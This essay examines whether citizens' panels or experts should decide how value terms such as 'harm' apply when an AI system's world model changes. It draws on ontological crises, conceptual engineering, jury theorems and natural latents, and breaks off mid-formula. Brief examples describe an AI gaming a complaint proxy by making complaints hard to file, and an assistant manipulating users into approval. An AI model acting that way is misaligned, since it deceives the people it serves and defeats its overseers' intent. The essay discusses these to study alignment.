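# Can citizens' deliberation settle how value words apply when an AI system's world model changes?

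## When a world model changes and a value word no longer fits

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts over time needs a way to predict what will happen, and its developers need a way to tell it what to protect, pursue or avoid. They often do this with value terms, which are ordinary words such as "harm", "person" and "consent". For example, the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models discusses how Claude should weigh the values at stake "when avoiding harm". People learned to use these words in a world of bodies, feelings and households. If a system comes to predict that world through quite different categories, someone has to decide what the words cover. Ordinary citizens might be able to do this, given time, information and discussion. How well they could do it, and how much of the job has to stay with experts, depends first on what exactly needs deciding.

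### World models and ontologies

A world model is the internal representation a system uses to predict what will happen, though researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists learned simulators, video generators, and models that predict actions together with observations. To cover all of these, it adopts a broad definition of a world model as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model keeps only the properties that matter for its purpose. For example, a weather model includes air pressure but not land ownership.

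Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot moves around a real living room, but its controller needs only the robot's position on a floor plan to steer it. By their definition, a neural network contains a world model if a simple function can recover this kind of simplified description from the network's internal activity.

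An ontology is the set of things and properties that a world model distinguishes. The vacuum cleaner's ontology might contain only places and obstacles. An instruction not to disturb anyone asleep on the sofa would then refer to people and sleep, which the world model does not represent.

Systems that pursue long tasks probably need a world model, and better systems need better ones. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified setting with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities. An agent that is competent enough at goals with several steps must have learned the chance that each action leads from one state to another, within an error that shrinks as the agent can handle longer goals. For an optimal agent and an outcome with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle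 51 sub-goals in a row and 0.05 if it can handle 201. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the model recoverable from such agents is worse.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that developers who train a system for longer and harder tasks should expect its world model to change, and its ontology may change too. The theorem can't be used to predict which categories an agent will use, because the mathematicians supply the states.

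### Ontological crises

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, introduced the problem of an agent whose goal refers to an ontology it no longer uses, and called this situation an ontological crisis. *Ontological crisis in humans*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a household robot that collects spare change. Its goal refers to coins, furniture and people. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics. The goal function now receives particles where it needs objects with shapes and colours, and the program crashes. The essay adds that people are in a similar position, or would be if they took physics seriously enough, because in everyday thinking pain works like a label on a person, and physics has no such label.

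De Blanc also proposed a repair. The agent starts with an old model and a utility function U, which gives each state in the old model a number, higher for better. It then adopts a new model, and U has no values for the new states. De Blanc builds a map, φ, from the new states back to the old ones, and values each new state x by what it maps to:

U′(x) = U(φ(x))

A new state x may resemble several old ones, so φ gives each old state a probability. U′(x) is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

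The result then depends on how φ is chosen. De Blanc wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, which requires a second map from old to new, and the two models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will show. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and has a program search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

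He tried this on a corridor. The old model has four positions. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The new model has five positions. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second new position to the second old one, and the fourth new position to the third old one. The middle position had no counterpart, so φ split it between the second old position (probability 0.503) and the third (0.496). The new utility function was 1 for the right end and 0 for everything else, which preserves the original goal.

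The method had an easy goal to work with, though, because both models have a right end. Suppose instead that the old goal had been to stand in the second position, with a utility of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then U′ gives the new middle position a utility of 0.503. This number reflects how well the second old position stands in for the middle one in predictions of movements and sensor readings. It does not express doubt about where the agent is, since the agent may know that it is in the middle of a five-place corridor. Nothing in the fitting procedure helps decide whether standing in the middle is about half as good as reaching the goal, just as good, or worthless. U does not appear in the quantity that de Blanc minimises, so two agents with the same models and opposite goals would end up with the same φ.

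The problem gets worse when one old category splits into several. All the new states that map to one old state receive the same utility, even if they differ in ways people would have cared about had they known. If the old model has a single state for "resident calm" and the new one distinguishes content residents from sedated ones, a map that sends both to "calm" gives them the same utility. The map might separate them if sedation led to different readings later on, but only because the distinction would help prediction, and it could just as easily separate two states whose difference matters to nobody.

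De Blanc called the method ad hoc, restricted it to models with finitely many states and noted that it needs too much computation for large ones. He also considered avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever the model. He rejected this because the inputs are only a proxy for what people care about, and the agent may learn to manipulate them. For example, an instruction to minimise logged complaints would still apply after any change of ontology, but a system could satisfy it by making complaints difficult to file.

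*Ontology identification*, another page on LessWrong, argues that a system would run into this problem well before any revolution in physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent the things its goal refers to.

### Four questions in one

Deciding what a value term covers in a new ontology (the reinterpretation question) involves answering at least four other questions, which require different kinds of knowledge.

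One question is what in the new model corresponds to what the old term picked out. *Ontology identification* describes a machine whose only goal is to make diamond, built by people who know about atoms but not about nuclei. The machine measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When its model comes to include nuclei, it makes sense to reinterpret "carbon atom" as an atom whose nucleus has six protons. A physicist can do this without consulting anybody's values. Value terms are harder to translate by purely technical means. Li and colleagues point out that descriptions such as "is socially toxic" resist formal definition, so researchers who look for them inside a network usually have to rely on human labellers.

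Carbon-14 raises a further difficulty for the diamond machine. It has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but is heavier by two neutrons. The difficulty is whether the word "carbon", as people used it before they knew about neutrons, already covered carbon-14. This is a question about meaning, and the evidence is how people use a word and what they say about a new case once someone has explained it to them.

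Sometimes the old usage of a term no longer works and people have to decide what it should cover from now on, which is the revision question. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of "death". Before the twentieth century, death could be defined by a stopped heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably went with it. Once surgeons could stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day, the definition moved to the brain. They note that a police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. They call the general phenomenon model splintering, in which the features a word refers to stop occurring together and the word no longer fits as well.

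*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes a similar split that AI systems might cause. Developers train an assistant to obtain consent, by which they mean explicit approval. The assistant becomes good at building rapport, and users approve things they would otherwise have refused. These users have given explicit approval without making an unmanipulated choice, and the original instruction does not distinguish the two. Spizzirri's larger thesis, that no fixed statement of values is enough for robust alignment, is much more contestable than the example.

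The fourth question, the weight question, is how much protection or priority the things covered should get. *Ontology identification* gives the example of chimpanzees. Even if everyone agreed on the facts about their brains and abilities, including the smaller frontal cortex and the lack of recursive language, people could still disagree about how much to care about them. The page treats this case as exactly analogous to carbon-14 and concludes that "rebinding the terms of a utility function decides a value-laden question". The conclusion seems right, but the analogy hides the difference between what a word covers and how much weight something should get. People could agree that the word "person" does not cover chimpanzees and still think that they owe chimpanzees a good deal.

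### An invented example

In this invented example, a company runs a system that drafts care plans for older people who live at home. The system must avoid plans that lead to "harm". Its first world model had a yes-or-no variable for harm, learned from incident reports. A new model predicts much better but has no such variable. Instead, it has several hundred others that track things like grip strength, sleep, daily routines and changes in what a person asks for.

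The developers use 1,000 forecasts to try out three candidate readings, which are proposed rules for applying the value term in the new ontology. Each forecast describes what would happen to one person under one plan.

| Candidate reading | What it counts as harm | Forecasts it adds | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Injury and felt distress | 40 | 40 |
| Middle | The above, and loss of capacity that nobody notices | 50 | 90 |
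| Broad | All of the above, and altered preferences that the person later endorses | 60 | 150 |

All three readings flag the same 40 forecasts and pass the same 850. They differ on the other 110. The middle reading flags 50 of these, including one in which a woman's meals arrive ready-made and she gradually loses the ability to cook, though neither she nor her daughter remarks on it. Only the broad reading flags the remaining 60. In one of them, a man likes to be alone, but his plan steers him into group activities until he prefers company, and he says afterwards that he is glad of it.

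De Blanc's method would deal with the disputed cases without discussion. The old model learned about harm from incident reports, which leave out losses that nobody noticed. Unless such losses showed up later, in falls for instance, a map fitted to predictions would probably place those 50 forecasts under "no harm". The narrow reading would then be chosen over the middle one because of how the company used to keep its records.

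Engineers and care specialists can say which new variables track what the old one tracked. They can also find out whether families and care workers already used "harm" for losses that went unnoticed. The case of the man who has come to like company is closer to revising what "harm" means, since people may never have needed a view on software that changes what someone wants. If all 150 forecasts count as harm, someone still has to decide whether losing the ability to cook is anywhere near as serious as a broken hip.

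### Lay panels and three senses of "settle"

A lay panel is a group of ordinary citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Organisers usually draw the members by lot and brief them with written material and expert testimony. Unlike respondents in an opinion poll, who answer with what they already know, panel members can question the experts and hear one another's reasons before they decide. For the care-planning system, a panel might read a sample of the 110 disputed forecasts, with an explanation of the new variables if anyone can provide one, and choose among the readings or write its own. Most evidence about such panels comes from other subjects, so it bears on a case like this only indirectly.

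A panel could settle the matter, in the sense of reaching a correct answer, only if there is one. In the comments on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, one participant argues that without a true boundary between what a concept covers and what it does not, there is nothing for a system to get right, and it is hard to see what a safety guarantee would guarantee. Another replies that the boundary need not extend to every case. If a machine takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, the question of whether the diamond survived may stay open. On the second view, a panel could be right or wrong about some of the 110 forecasts, but the rest would have no correct answer.

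A panel can also settle a question the way an election settles who governs, by reaching a legitimate decision. The people affected by the decision have reason to accept it because of who made it and how, even if they would have chosen differently. A panel can do this even if there is no fact about what "harm" covers, but it needs some claim to decide for the woman who used to cook and for everyone else whose plan the system will draft. Knowing the correct answer would not by itself give an expert that claim.

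The developers also need a rule precise enough that different people, and the software, should get the same result when they apply it to the same forecast. After a long and fair discussion, a panel might agree, to every member's satisfaction, that harm includes "serious" loss of capacity. The developers would still not know how many of the 50 forecasts to flag.

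## Who has authority over what a value word covers

The developers of the care-planning system might prefer to skip the panel and ask experts what "harm" covers. People already let experts decide what many words cover. Most buyers of gold rings want real gold but can't tell it from a good imitation, so they rely on people who can test the metal. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, in which everybody who cares about gold needs the word but only a few speakers need to know how to recognise the metal. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two trees were exactly the same. He could still use "elm" to talk about elms, because other English speakers knew the difference.

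### Does "harm" work like "gold"?

In Putnam's account, experts discover what counts as gold or water rather than decide it. Speakers point to samples, such as the liquid in a lake, and use "water" for those samples and anything else of the same kind. Scientists then find out what makes something the same kind. Putnam imagined a planet whose seas contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. A visitor from Earth in 1750 would have called it water. Putnam thought the visitor would have been mistaken, even though no chemist alive then could have corrected the mistake. Chemists have authority over "water" because they are good at investigating something that speakers were already talking about.

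People could collect samples of harm too, such as a broken hip, an infected bedsore or a night spent terrified and alone. They would then need to know what a new case must have in common with the samples to count as harm. For water, chemical composition is a good answer because it explains why all the samples boil, freeze and dissolve salt as they do. Suppose the care system's new model contains a stress-related variable that rose in every past incident of harm, but doesn't rise for the woman who gradually loses the ability to cook. If "harm" worked like "water", the developers would have discovered that her plan does her no harm. Most people would probably conclude instead that the variable measures something other than harm, or only one kind of harm.

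Some words, such as Putnam's example "chair", involve no division of labour. "Harm" seems to fall somewhere between "chair" and "gold". A doctor knows that a painless lump can be more dangerous than a painful bruise, and a patient who wants to avoid harm should listen. The doctor knows what the lump will lead to, but both of them already knew that an early death would be bad for the patient. An occupational therapist could likewise predict that the woman will not cook again, and what else she may stop doing, but can't tell from training in therapy whether the loss is a harm if she never minds it.

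The word "person" is a similar case. In *Kinds of Kinds*, Sawyer distinguishes the kinds that natural scientists study, such as charge and mass, from social kinds, such as marriage and poverty, and from traditional philosophical kinds, such as truth and knowledge. Biologists can say which organisms are human, and lawyers can say that a company is a legal person, but neither answer helps much in deciding whether a detailed simulation of a human brain would be a person whom others have to respect.

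Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, borrows from Putnam to explain value words. He distinguishes their core meaning, the lowest common denominator that speakers share because they need to coordinate, from a further, "noumenal" meaning. The core meaning of "harm" would include the broken hip, but it probably wouldn't decide the case of the man whose plan steers him into company until he prefers it. It is also hard to name the specialists to whom speakers have left the rest of the word's meaning.

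Even where experts plainly have authority over a word, they sometimes have to choose what it covers. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. Telescopes can measure Pluto's size and orbit, but astronomers had to choose whether to count it as a planet. They could reasonably decide this themselves because they are the main users of the word and little outside their work depends on it. A care company's definition of "harm" has much larger consequences, mostly for people who will never see the definition.

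### Moral experts

If doctors and engineers lack the relevant knowledge, moral philosophers might have it. They have time to think, know the standard arguments, and are practised at finding inconsistencies. A philosopher might point out that anyone who thinks an undetected theft harms its victim has some reason to say the same about an unnoticed loss of ability. A panel could benefit from that kind of help, whoever makes the decision.

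People can defer to moral experts only if they can identify them. A buyer who doubts a jeweller can send the ring to a laboratory whose methods have a track record, but no later measurement can check a verdict on the man who came to like company. Capable philosophers also disagree about whether changing what someone wants can harm him, so a developer who wanted to defer would need moral judgment to choose which one to believe. Experimenters have tested whether philosophers' verdicts on cases are steadier than other people's, but a steady verdict may still be wrong.

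There also seems to be something wrong with taking a moral view purely on someone's word, though people don't object to taking an expert's word on what counts as gold. If a care worker tells the man that it was fine to change his preferences because a professor said so, she has given him no reason he can assess, even if the professor is right.

Some people think about moral questions more carefully than others, but it is hard to turn that difference into authority that others have grounds to accept.

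Philosophers who work on revising concepts have a related debate about their own role. Andow (2020), in *Fully experimental conceptual engineering*, argues that revising concepts could succeed using only experimental methods, with no special role for armchair philosophers. That would suit the meaning question well. However, *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics* (2022) argues against the optimistic view that finding out which concepts we should use will be easier than traditional philosophy. Asking only which definition of "harm" is best, for example, probably won't avoid the hard moral questions about harm.

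### Disputes about how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people can mean different things by a word and still disagree, because they can disagree about how to use it. Their paper opens with a story from the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which a missionary arrives on an island of cannibals. The missionary and the cannibals both use "good" as a general term of praise, but they apply it to different people and actions. Plunkett and Sundell reject the common philosophical argument that, since the two sides can genuinely disagree about what is good, they must mean the same thing by the word.

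In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. On their account, the speakers negotiate over such matters as how to use their words, which concepts to employ and how to make vague terms precise, rather than assert conflicting contents.

Two people at the care company, Anna and Ben, might disagree about whether the meal plan harms the woman who used to cook. Ben uses "harm" in the middle sense, which includes losses that nobody notices, and says it does. Anna uses the narrow sense and says it doesn't. Given what each of them means, both statements are true. Pointing this out won't end the argument, because the system will avoid whatever the company classes as harm, and they disagree about which definition the company should use.

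If a reinterpretation question is of this kind, expertise in the new model does not answer it. An engineer could tell Anna and Ben exactly what will happen to the woman's grip strength and daily routine, and they could believe all of this and still disagree. The engineer can still correct their factual mistakes. If Anna opposes Ben's definition because she thinks it would flag half of all plans, the engineer can tell her that it flags 90 forecasts out of 1,000.

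Existing usage can also favour one side. Two people who argue about whether Buffalo is in the Midwest may really be arguing about how to use "the Midwest". If they need the answer for census statistics, the official regions settle it, and Buffalo is not in the Midwest. If families and care workers have long used "harm" for losses that went unnoticed, then Anna is wrong about what the word means. She may still propose that the company use it more narrowly, but she has to defend this as a change.

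Critics doubt that arguments about value are really about words. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The care example gives this some support. Anna and Ben could drop the word "harm", call their definitions H1 and H2, and agree completely about what each covers, yet still disagree about which one the system should avoid. This counts against the idea that they were only negotiating over a word, but it gives the engineer no more authority than before. Rast objects that Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they say that speakers negotiate the best use of a word on the basis of its prior social role. "Harm" already has such a role, since people use it to blame, compensate and forbid. Anna and Ben each want it to cover certain cases because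 they already have a view about how the company should treat those cases.

### Revising a word for a purpose

The philosopher Sally Haslanger has argued that it is important to work out both what we mean by words such as "gender" and "race" and what we should mean by them. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes three projects in her work. The conceptual project is to work out what our concept of something is. The descriptive project is to find out, by looking at the world, what kind of thing, if any, our usage tracks. The analytical project, which Haslanger later called ameliorative, is to work out the point of having the concept and what concept would serve it best. These correspond fairly closely to the meaning, translation and revision questions. None of them is the weight question, though someone who knows what a concept is for will often have a view about how much weight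 it should carry.

In her ameliorative work on gender and race, Haslanger holds that we can't learn what these are from the world alone, and that "it is up to us to decide". She defines being a woman partly in terms of social subordination because she wants a concept that helps people see and fight injustice. She acknowledges that the philosopher Jennifer Saul has raised powerful objections, including that people do not ordinarily use the word "woman" this way and that the definition seems to imply that a woman whom nobody subordinates is not a woman. A concept designed for one purpose may therefore serve others badly.

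The care company could ask what it needs the word "harm" for. If the purpose is to avoid lawsuits, the narrow reading might be enough. If it is to help people keep living the lives they had, the middle reading is better. If it is to stop software from reshaping people to fit its plans, only the broad reading is enough. Care specialists and engineers can say how well each reading would serve each purpose, but someone still has to decide which purposes are legitimate and which matter most. Groups with different aims could revise the same word differently without any of them being wrong about the facts.

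Engineers shouldn't get to choose the definition just because theirs will be the most exact. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) asks why people should recognise the authority of a concept that someone has designed for them. Greater precision or consistency generally gives them a reason only if they were already aiming at these, as scientists often are. In other cases, the designer has to look at what the concept does for the people who use it. The developers need a precise rule, but the woman who used to cook has no reason to accept a definition of harm simply because the software can compute it.

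### Imposing a concept from above

Conceptual engineering is philosophers' term for assessing and improving concepts. Many philosophers regret how hard it is to get people to adopt an improved concept, but Queloz and Bieber (2021) argue in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* that a liberal democracy has good reasons to keep it hard.

Queloz and Bieber think that concepts can be controlled. The World Health Organization publishes and revises an international classification of diseases, and clinicians, lawyers and insurers coordinate on its categories. Lawyers learn their concepts through long training and accept revisions from recognised authorities. A state could in principle extend such control to the whole of life through what Queloz and Bieber call a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering.

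Queloz and Bieber take their liberal argument from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought the main job of political institutions is to protect weaker people from abuse by the powerful. A body that can improve everybody's concepts can also make them worse, and it may later fall into the wrong hands. Queloz and Bieber cite Victor Klemperer's account of language under the Nazis. For twelve years, newspapers, broadcasts and school books increasingly used "heroism" only for military bravery. Klemperer found that young people who sincerely wanted to correct their education still thought of heroism this way.

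The democratic argument is about consent. A democratic government needs the consent of the people it governs, who give or withhold it using concepts such as legitimacy. If the government controls what they understand by legitimacy, it can produce their consent whenever it likes, but as Queloz and Bieber put it, "engineered consent is not real consent". Voting on the concepts first does not solve the problem, because each vote would shape how people think, including the next voters, and after a while the votes would no longer be an independent check.

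This affects the case for lay panels as much as the case for experts. The power to fix what "harm" means for everyone would be dangerous even if a single panel of ordinary people held it and deliberated well. Queloz and Bieber accept central control in areas such as law and medicine, where people must coordinate, and do not claim that this reason outweighs all others. They ask that the control apply only to a particular domain, that the people who revise a concept say so openly, and that others be able to hold them accountable, for instance by voting them out. The care company could confine its definition to care planning, publish it as its own choice, and let residents and families elect the committee that revises it.

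One objection to the argument is that if the concepts people use now are already unjust, making them difficult to change protects the injustice. Queloz and Bieber answer that the people who benefit from unjust concepts tend to be powerful already, and would probably capture any new power over concepts and use it to prevent change. Defenders of conceptual engineering also point out that the way people speak can change without control from above. People often adopt a usage because those they look to in such matters have adopted it and think that others should. Reformers could persuade that smaller group with arguments, and then persuade everyone else that the group has good reasons. This looks compatible with liberal democracy. But the same mechanism also works through intimidation, if a group declares itself the authority on a word and publicly shames those who don't comply. The method's acceptability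 depends on whether reformers persuade people or intimidate them.

Queloz and Bieber value the gap between prescribing a concept and being able to enforce it, because the gap forces reformers to persuade people. An AI developer has no such gap inside its own system. When the care company installs a new reading, every plan changes without anyone having to persuade the residents. This does not give the company control over how families talk, although families who regularly receive reports of "no harm predicted" may come to use "harm" as the reports do. The company also cannot respect Queloz and Bieber's argument by leaving the concept alone. Once it has replaced the world model, it has to install some reading, even if only the one that best fits the old records.

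### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

If experts have no special claim to decide, a large group might still be more likely than one person to get the answer right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for this in 1785. Suppose that n people, where n is odd, vote on two options, one of which is correct. Each votes correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is correct if more than half of them are, and the probability of this is

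P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

If each of three voters has a probability p = 0.55 of being right, all three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two are right with probability 0.408, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time, because individual errors increasingly cancel out. But if p is 0.45, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. Anyone relying on the theorem therefore needs some reason to think that the members are more likely to be right than wrong about the question. They may not be for the translation question, since lay people who try to say which of several hundred variables correspond to an old one could easily share a mistake that an engineer would avoid.

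Panel members also don't vote independently, because they read the same briefing, hear the same experts and talk to each other. Dietrich and List analyse the problem of shared evidence in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They argue that Condorcet's independence assumption requires that nothing between the true state of the world and the voters influences all the votes. In courtrooms and many expert panels, the shared body of evidence is such an influence.

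Suppose that the briefing points towards the right answer with probability 0.8, and that each member votes correctly with probability 0.65 when it does and 0.35 when it is misleading. A single member is then right 59% of the time (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59). The table compares a panel that shares this briefing with a group of independent voters who are each right 59% of the time.

| Number of voters | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, shared briefing |
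|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 25 | 82% | 76% |
| 101 | 97% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

In this model, no number of voters can get the panel above 80%, because a larger panel only becomes more certain to follow the briefing, even when it is wrong. The company would do better to spend money on the briefing than on more members.

Discussion can have a similar effect. Suppose that each member would be right with probability 0.55 but has some chance r of copying a confident speaker instead. When that speaker is wrong, each member is right with probability (1 − r) × 0.55. If r exceeds 1/11, this falls below one half, and a larger group is then more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue more generally that voters' independence and competence are in tension. They think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified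 assumptions, but they defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable.

The theorem also applies only if there is a correct option, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. The translation question meets this condition, at least when the standards for a good match are clear. The meaning question often meets it too, and ordinary speakers should be fairly competent at answering it, since the answer depends on how people like them use the word. But a survey might answer it better than a panel, because discussion can change the usage the company is trying to learn about.

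The assumption is much more doubtful for the revision question. If the company has already fixed a purpose, one reading may serve it better than another, and voters can be right or wrong about which does. If voters disagree about the purpose, there may be no independently correct answer, and so no probability p of choosing it. The theorem would then not apply to the vote, however large the majority. The weight question has the same difficulty unless there are moral facts about how serious each harm is, and even philosophers who believe in such facts can't measure how often a panel identifies them correctly.

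### Landemore's argument from diversity

The political theorist Hélène Landemore puts less weight on the number of votes and more on differences in how people think. She draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about problem solvers who take turns improving a proposal until each can improve it no further. Very able people with similar training tend to get stuck at the same points, whereas someone in a diverse group can usually find a further improvement. Under certain conditions, a random group of varied problem solvers will therefore outperform a group of the best individuals. Since nobody knows in advance which differences will be useful, Landemore favours choosing members by lot.

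A panel on the care system might, for a while, refine its definition of harm by drawing on members' experience. One member proposes counting any loss of ability as harm. A retired bus driver says he was glad to give up driving, so the panel adds an exception for losses the person welcomes. A woman who looked after her mother replies that her mother welcomed everything that saved other people trouble, so the panel narrows the exception. Three care specialists might have missed both points.

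Critics of the argument, including the mathematician Abigail Thompson, object that the theorem's conclusion is largely built into its assumptions. One assumption is that for every proposal short of the best, some member can improve it. This probably fails for the translation question, since perhaps no lay member can improve an engineer's map between two models. Another assumption is that everyone scores proposals in the same way. If one member values independence above comfort and another values comfort above independence, each may see the other's improvements as steps backwards, and they can undo each other's changes forever. Such diversity does not help a group find the best answer, because its members disagree about what would make an answer best. Landemore's argument therefore supports using a panel to find overlooked cases and consequences much more than it supports the panel's verdict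 on how to weigh them.

### People outside the panel

A panel could still have a claim to decide even if it isn't especially likely to find a correct answer. Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that a democratic assembly publicly treats people as equals by giving each an equal say in collective decisions, and that this gives democracy intrinsic value. This argument fits the revision and weight questions well, because people can have an equal say about a matter that has no correct answer. But a panel of 25 people gives a say only to its members, and everyone else had at most an equal chance of selection.

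Lafont defends an objection of this kind in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*. In her book on democracy without shortcuts, she criticises proposals that would require people to defer blindly to others. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, an essay on the book, identifies these others as majorities, experts and randomly selected citizens. Lafont's alternative is a long process in which citizens form a political will together.

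Panels are attractive because their members learn things that other people don't know, but this also creates the difficulty. The panel was hardly necessary if its members end up agreeing with everyone else, but if they don't, the rest of the public has to accept a conclusion it does not share, from people it did not choose. If the daughter of the woman who used to cook hears that a panel of people like her has decided that her mother's loss is not a harm, it isn't much of an answer to tell her that she would have agreed if she had attended.

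Some of Lafont's critics think "blind" is too strong. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2*, a 2024 blog post, argues that the public could scrutinise a legislative chamber chosen by lot if it shared power with an elected chamber, since anything it passed would then be openly debated. Others reply that no large society could function if it needed everyone's full agreement, and that people who defer can still judge for themselves whom to trust, on what subject and how far. The daughter might reasonably trust a panel that published its reasons, had no financial ties to the company and included people who care for their parents. If the company's engineers choose the reading instead, she still has to defer to them, probably with less information.

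Lafont still worries that panels with the power to decide lack accountability, and she prefers participatory uses of panels to empowered ones. A participatory panel would publish a recommendation on what "harm" should cover, and families, care workers and elected politicians would debate it before anyone adopted it. This could work for a definition that stays in force for years. It would be much harder if the company replaced its world model every few months and each new model produced another hundred disputed forecasts, because few people outside the panel would have time to follow the debate.

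## Whether a system's new categories can be explained to a panel

Panel members can judge a new variable only if someone can explain it to them. Some of the care system's new variables, such as grip strength, are familiar, but others may track patterns that nobody has a word for. The company would have to find a way to explain those patterns before anyone outside the engineering team could say whether they had anything to do with harm.

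### When a category carries over from one model to another

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when two models that make the same predictions must share a category. They studied latent variables, which a model uses to explain its observations but which nobody observes directly.

Suppose a nurse tests a woman's grip on Monday and again on Tuesday, using a device that shows either "weak" or "strong". Beforehand, her grip is equally likely to be either, and each reading is right 80% of the time. The grip program has a latent variable for her actual grip. If Monday's reading is "strong", her grip is strong with probability 0.8, so the program predicts another "strong" on Tuesday with probability 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The diary program has no variable for grip. It stores Monday's reading and predicts that Tuesday's will match it with probability 0.68. The two programs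 make the same predictions about the readings, but only the grip program represents the woman's grip.

Wentworth and Lorell set two conditions for a latent variable. The first, mediation, requires that someone who knows the variable's value learns nothing more about Tuesday's reading from Monday's. The woman's grip meets this condition because the device's errors on the two days are independent. The diary entry also meets it, but only trivially, because someone who knows the entry already knows everything Monday's reading could tell them.

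The other condition is redundancy. Monday's readings alone must be enough to work out the variable's value, and so must Tuesday's. With one reading a day, the woman's grip fails this condition, because the reading is wrong one time in five. But if the nurse takes 25 readings each day, the majority is wrong only about four times in 10,000, so either day's readings are enough to work out her grip almost exactly.

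A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that its value follows from the latent variables of any other model that makes the same predictions about the two days, provided those variables also meet the mediation condition. Those variables must carry whatever Monday and Tuesday have in common. This includes the woman's grip, since anyone can work it out from either day, so the other model must contain it in some form. The diary program stores all 25 of Monday's readings, and an engineer can recover her grip by taking the majority.

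They also prove that no other variables have this guarantee, because a rival model can always do what the diary program does and use one day's readings as its latent variable. With one reading a day, an engineer who looks inside the diary program for the woman's grip will find only Monday's reading, because the program contains nothing else.

The theorem allows for small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves her with about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

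If the conditions fail, engineers lose the guarantee of a translation, but one may still exist. They would have to check whether the new model contains the old variable. The conditions fail quite often. Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be determined exactly from either one alone and accounts for everything they have in common. The temperature of a gas comes close, because any sizeable part of the gas gives the same estimate.

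The care company could check an old value term against these conditions before trusting any map to the new model, since a method like de Blanc's returns its best map even when that map is poor. A broken hip shows up in the hospital record, the daughter's account and how the resident walks, so a good model of any two of these probably has to represent it somehow. The woman who gradually loses the ability to cook is a harder case, because a model could predict the company's records perfectly without representing a loss that nobody recorded. The guarantee is therefore likely to hold for the harms everyone agrees about and fail for many of the disputed ones.

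A panel also needs the new variables translated into terms its members understand. The theorem covers this translation too, but only for events that people predict as well as the model does. The company adopted the new model because it predicts much better, and where it does, its predictions no longer match people's. Engineers could still look for parts of residents' lives that people and the model predict equally well, and start their explanation there.

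Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls natural latents "a first answer" to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express. Even where our concepts can express the system's, someone still has to find the right words, and Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to do that. They are fairly optimistic about how often concepts converge in practice, because babies learn new words from a handful of examples and researchers have found what look like human concepts inside neural networks. But this evidence mostly concerns categories people already had, and a panel would need the most help with new ones.

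### Features that an evaluator misses

People can also miss something in a forecast even though they have the concept. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model a person who rates an AI system's behaviour. The person's ontology is a finite set of features. Every course of events has each feature to some degree, and the person likes or dislikes each feature to some degree. The value of a course of events is the sum over all the features:

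value = Σ (strength of the feature) × (weight the person gives it)

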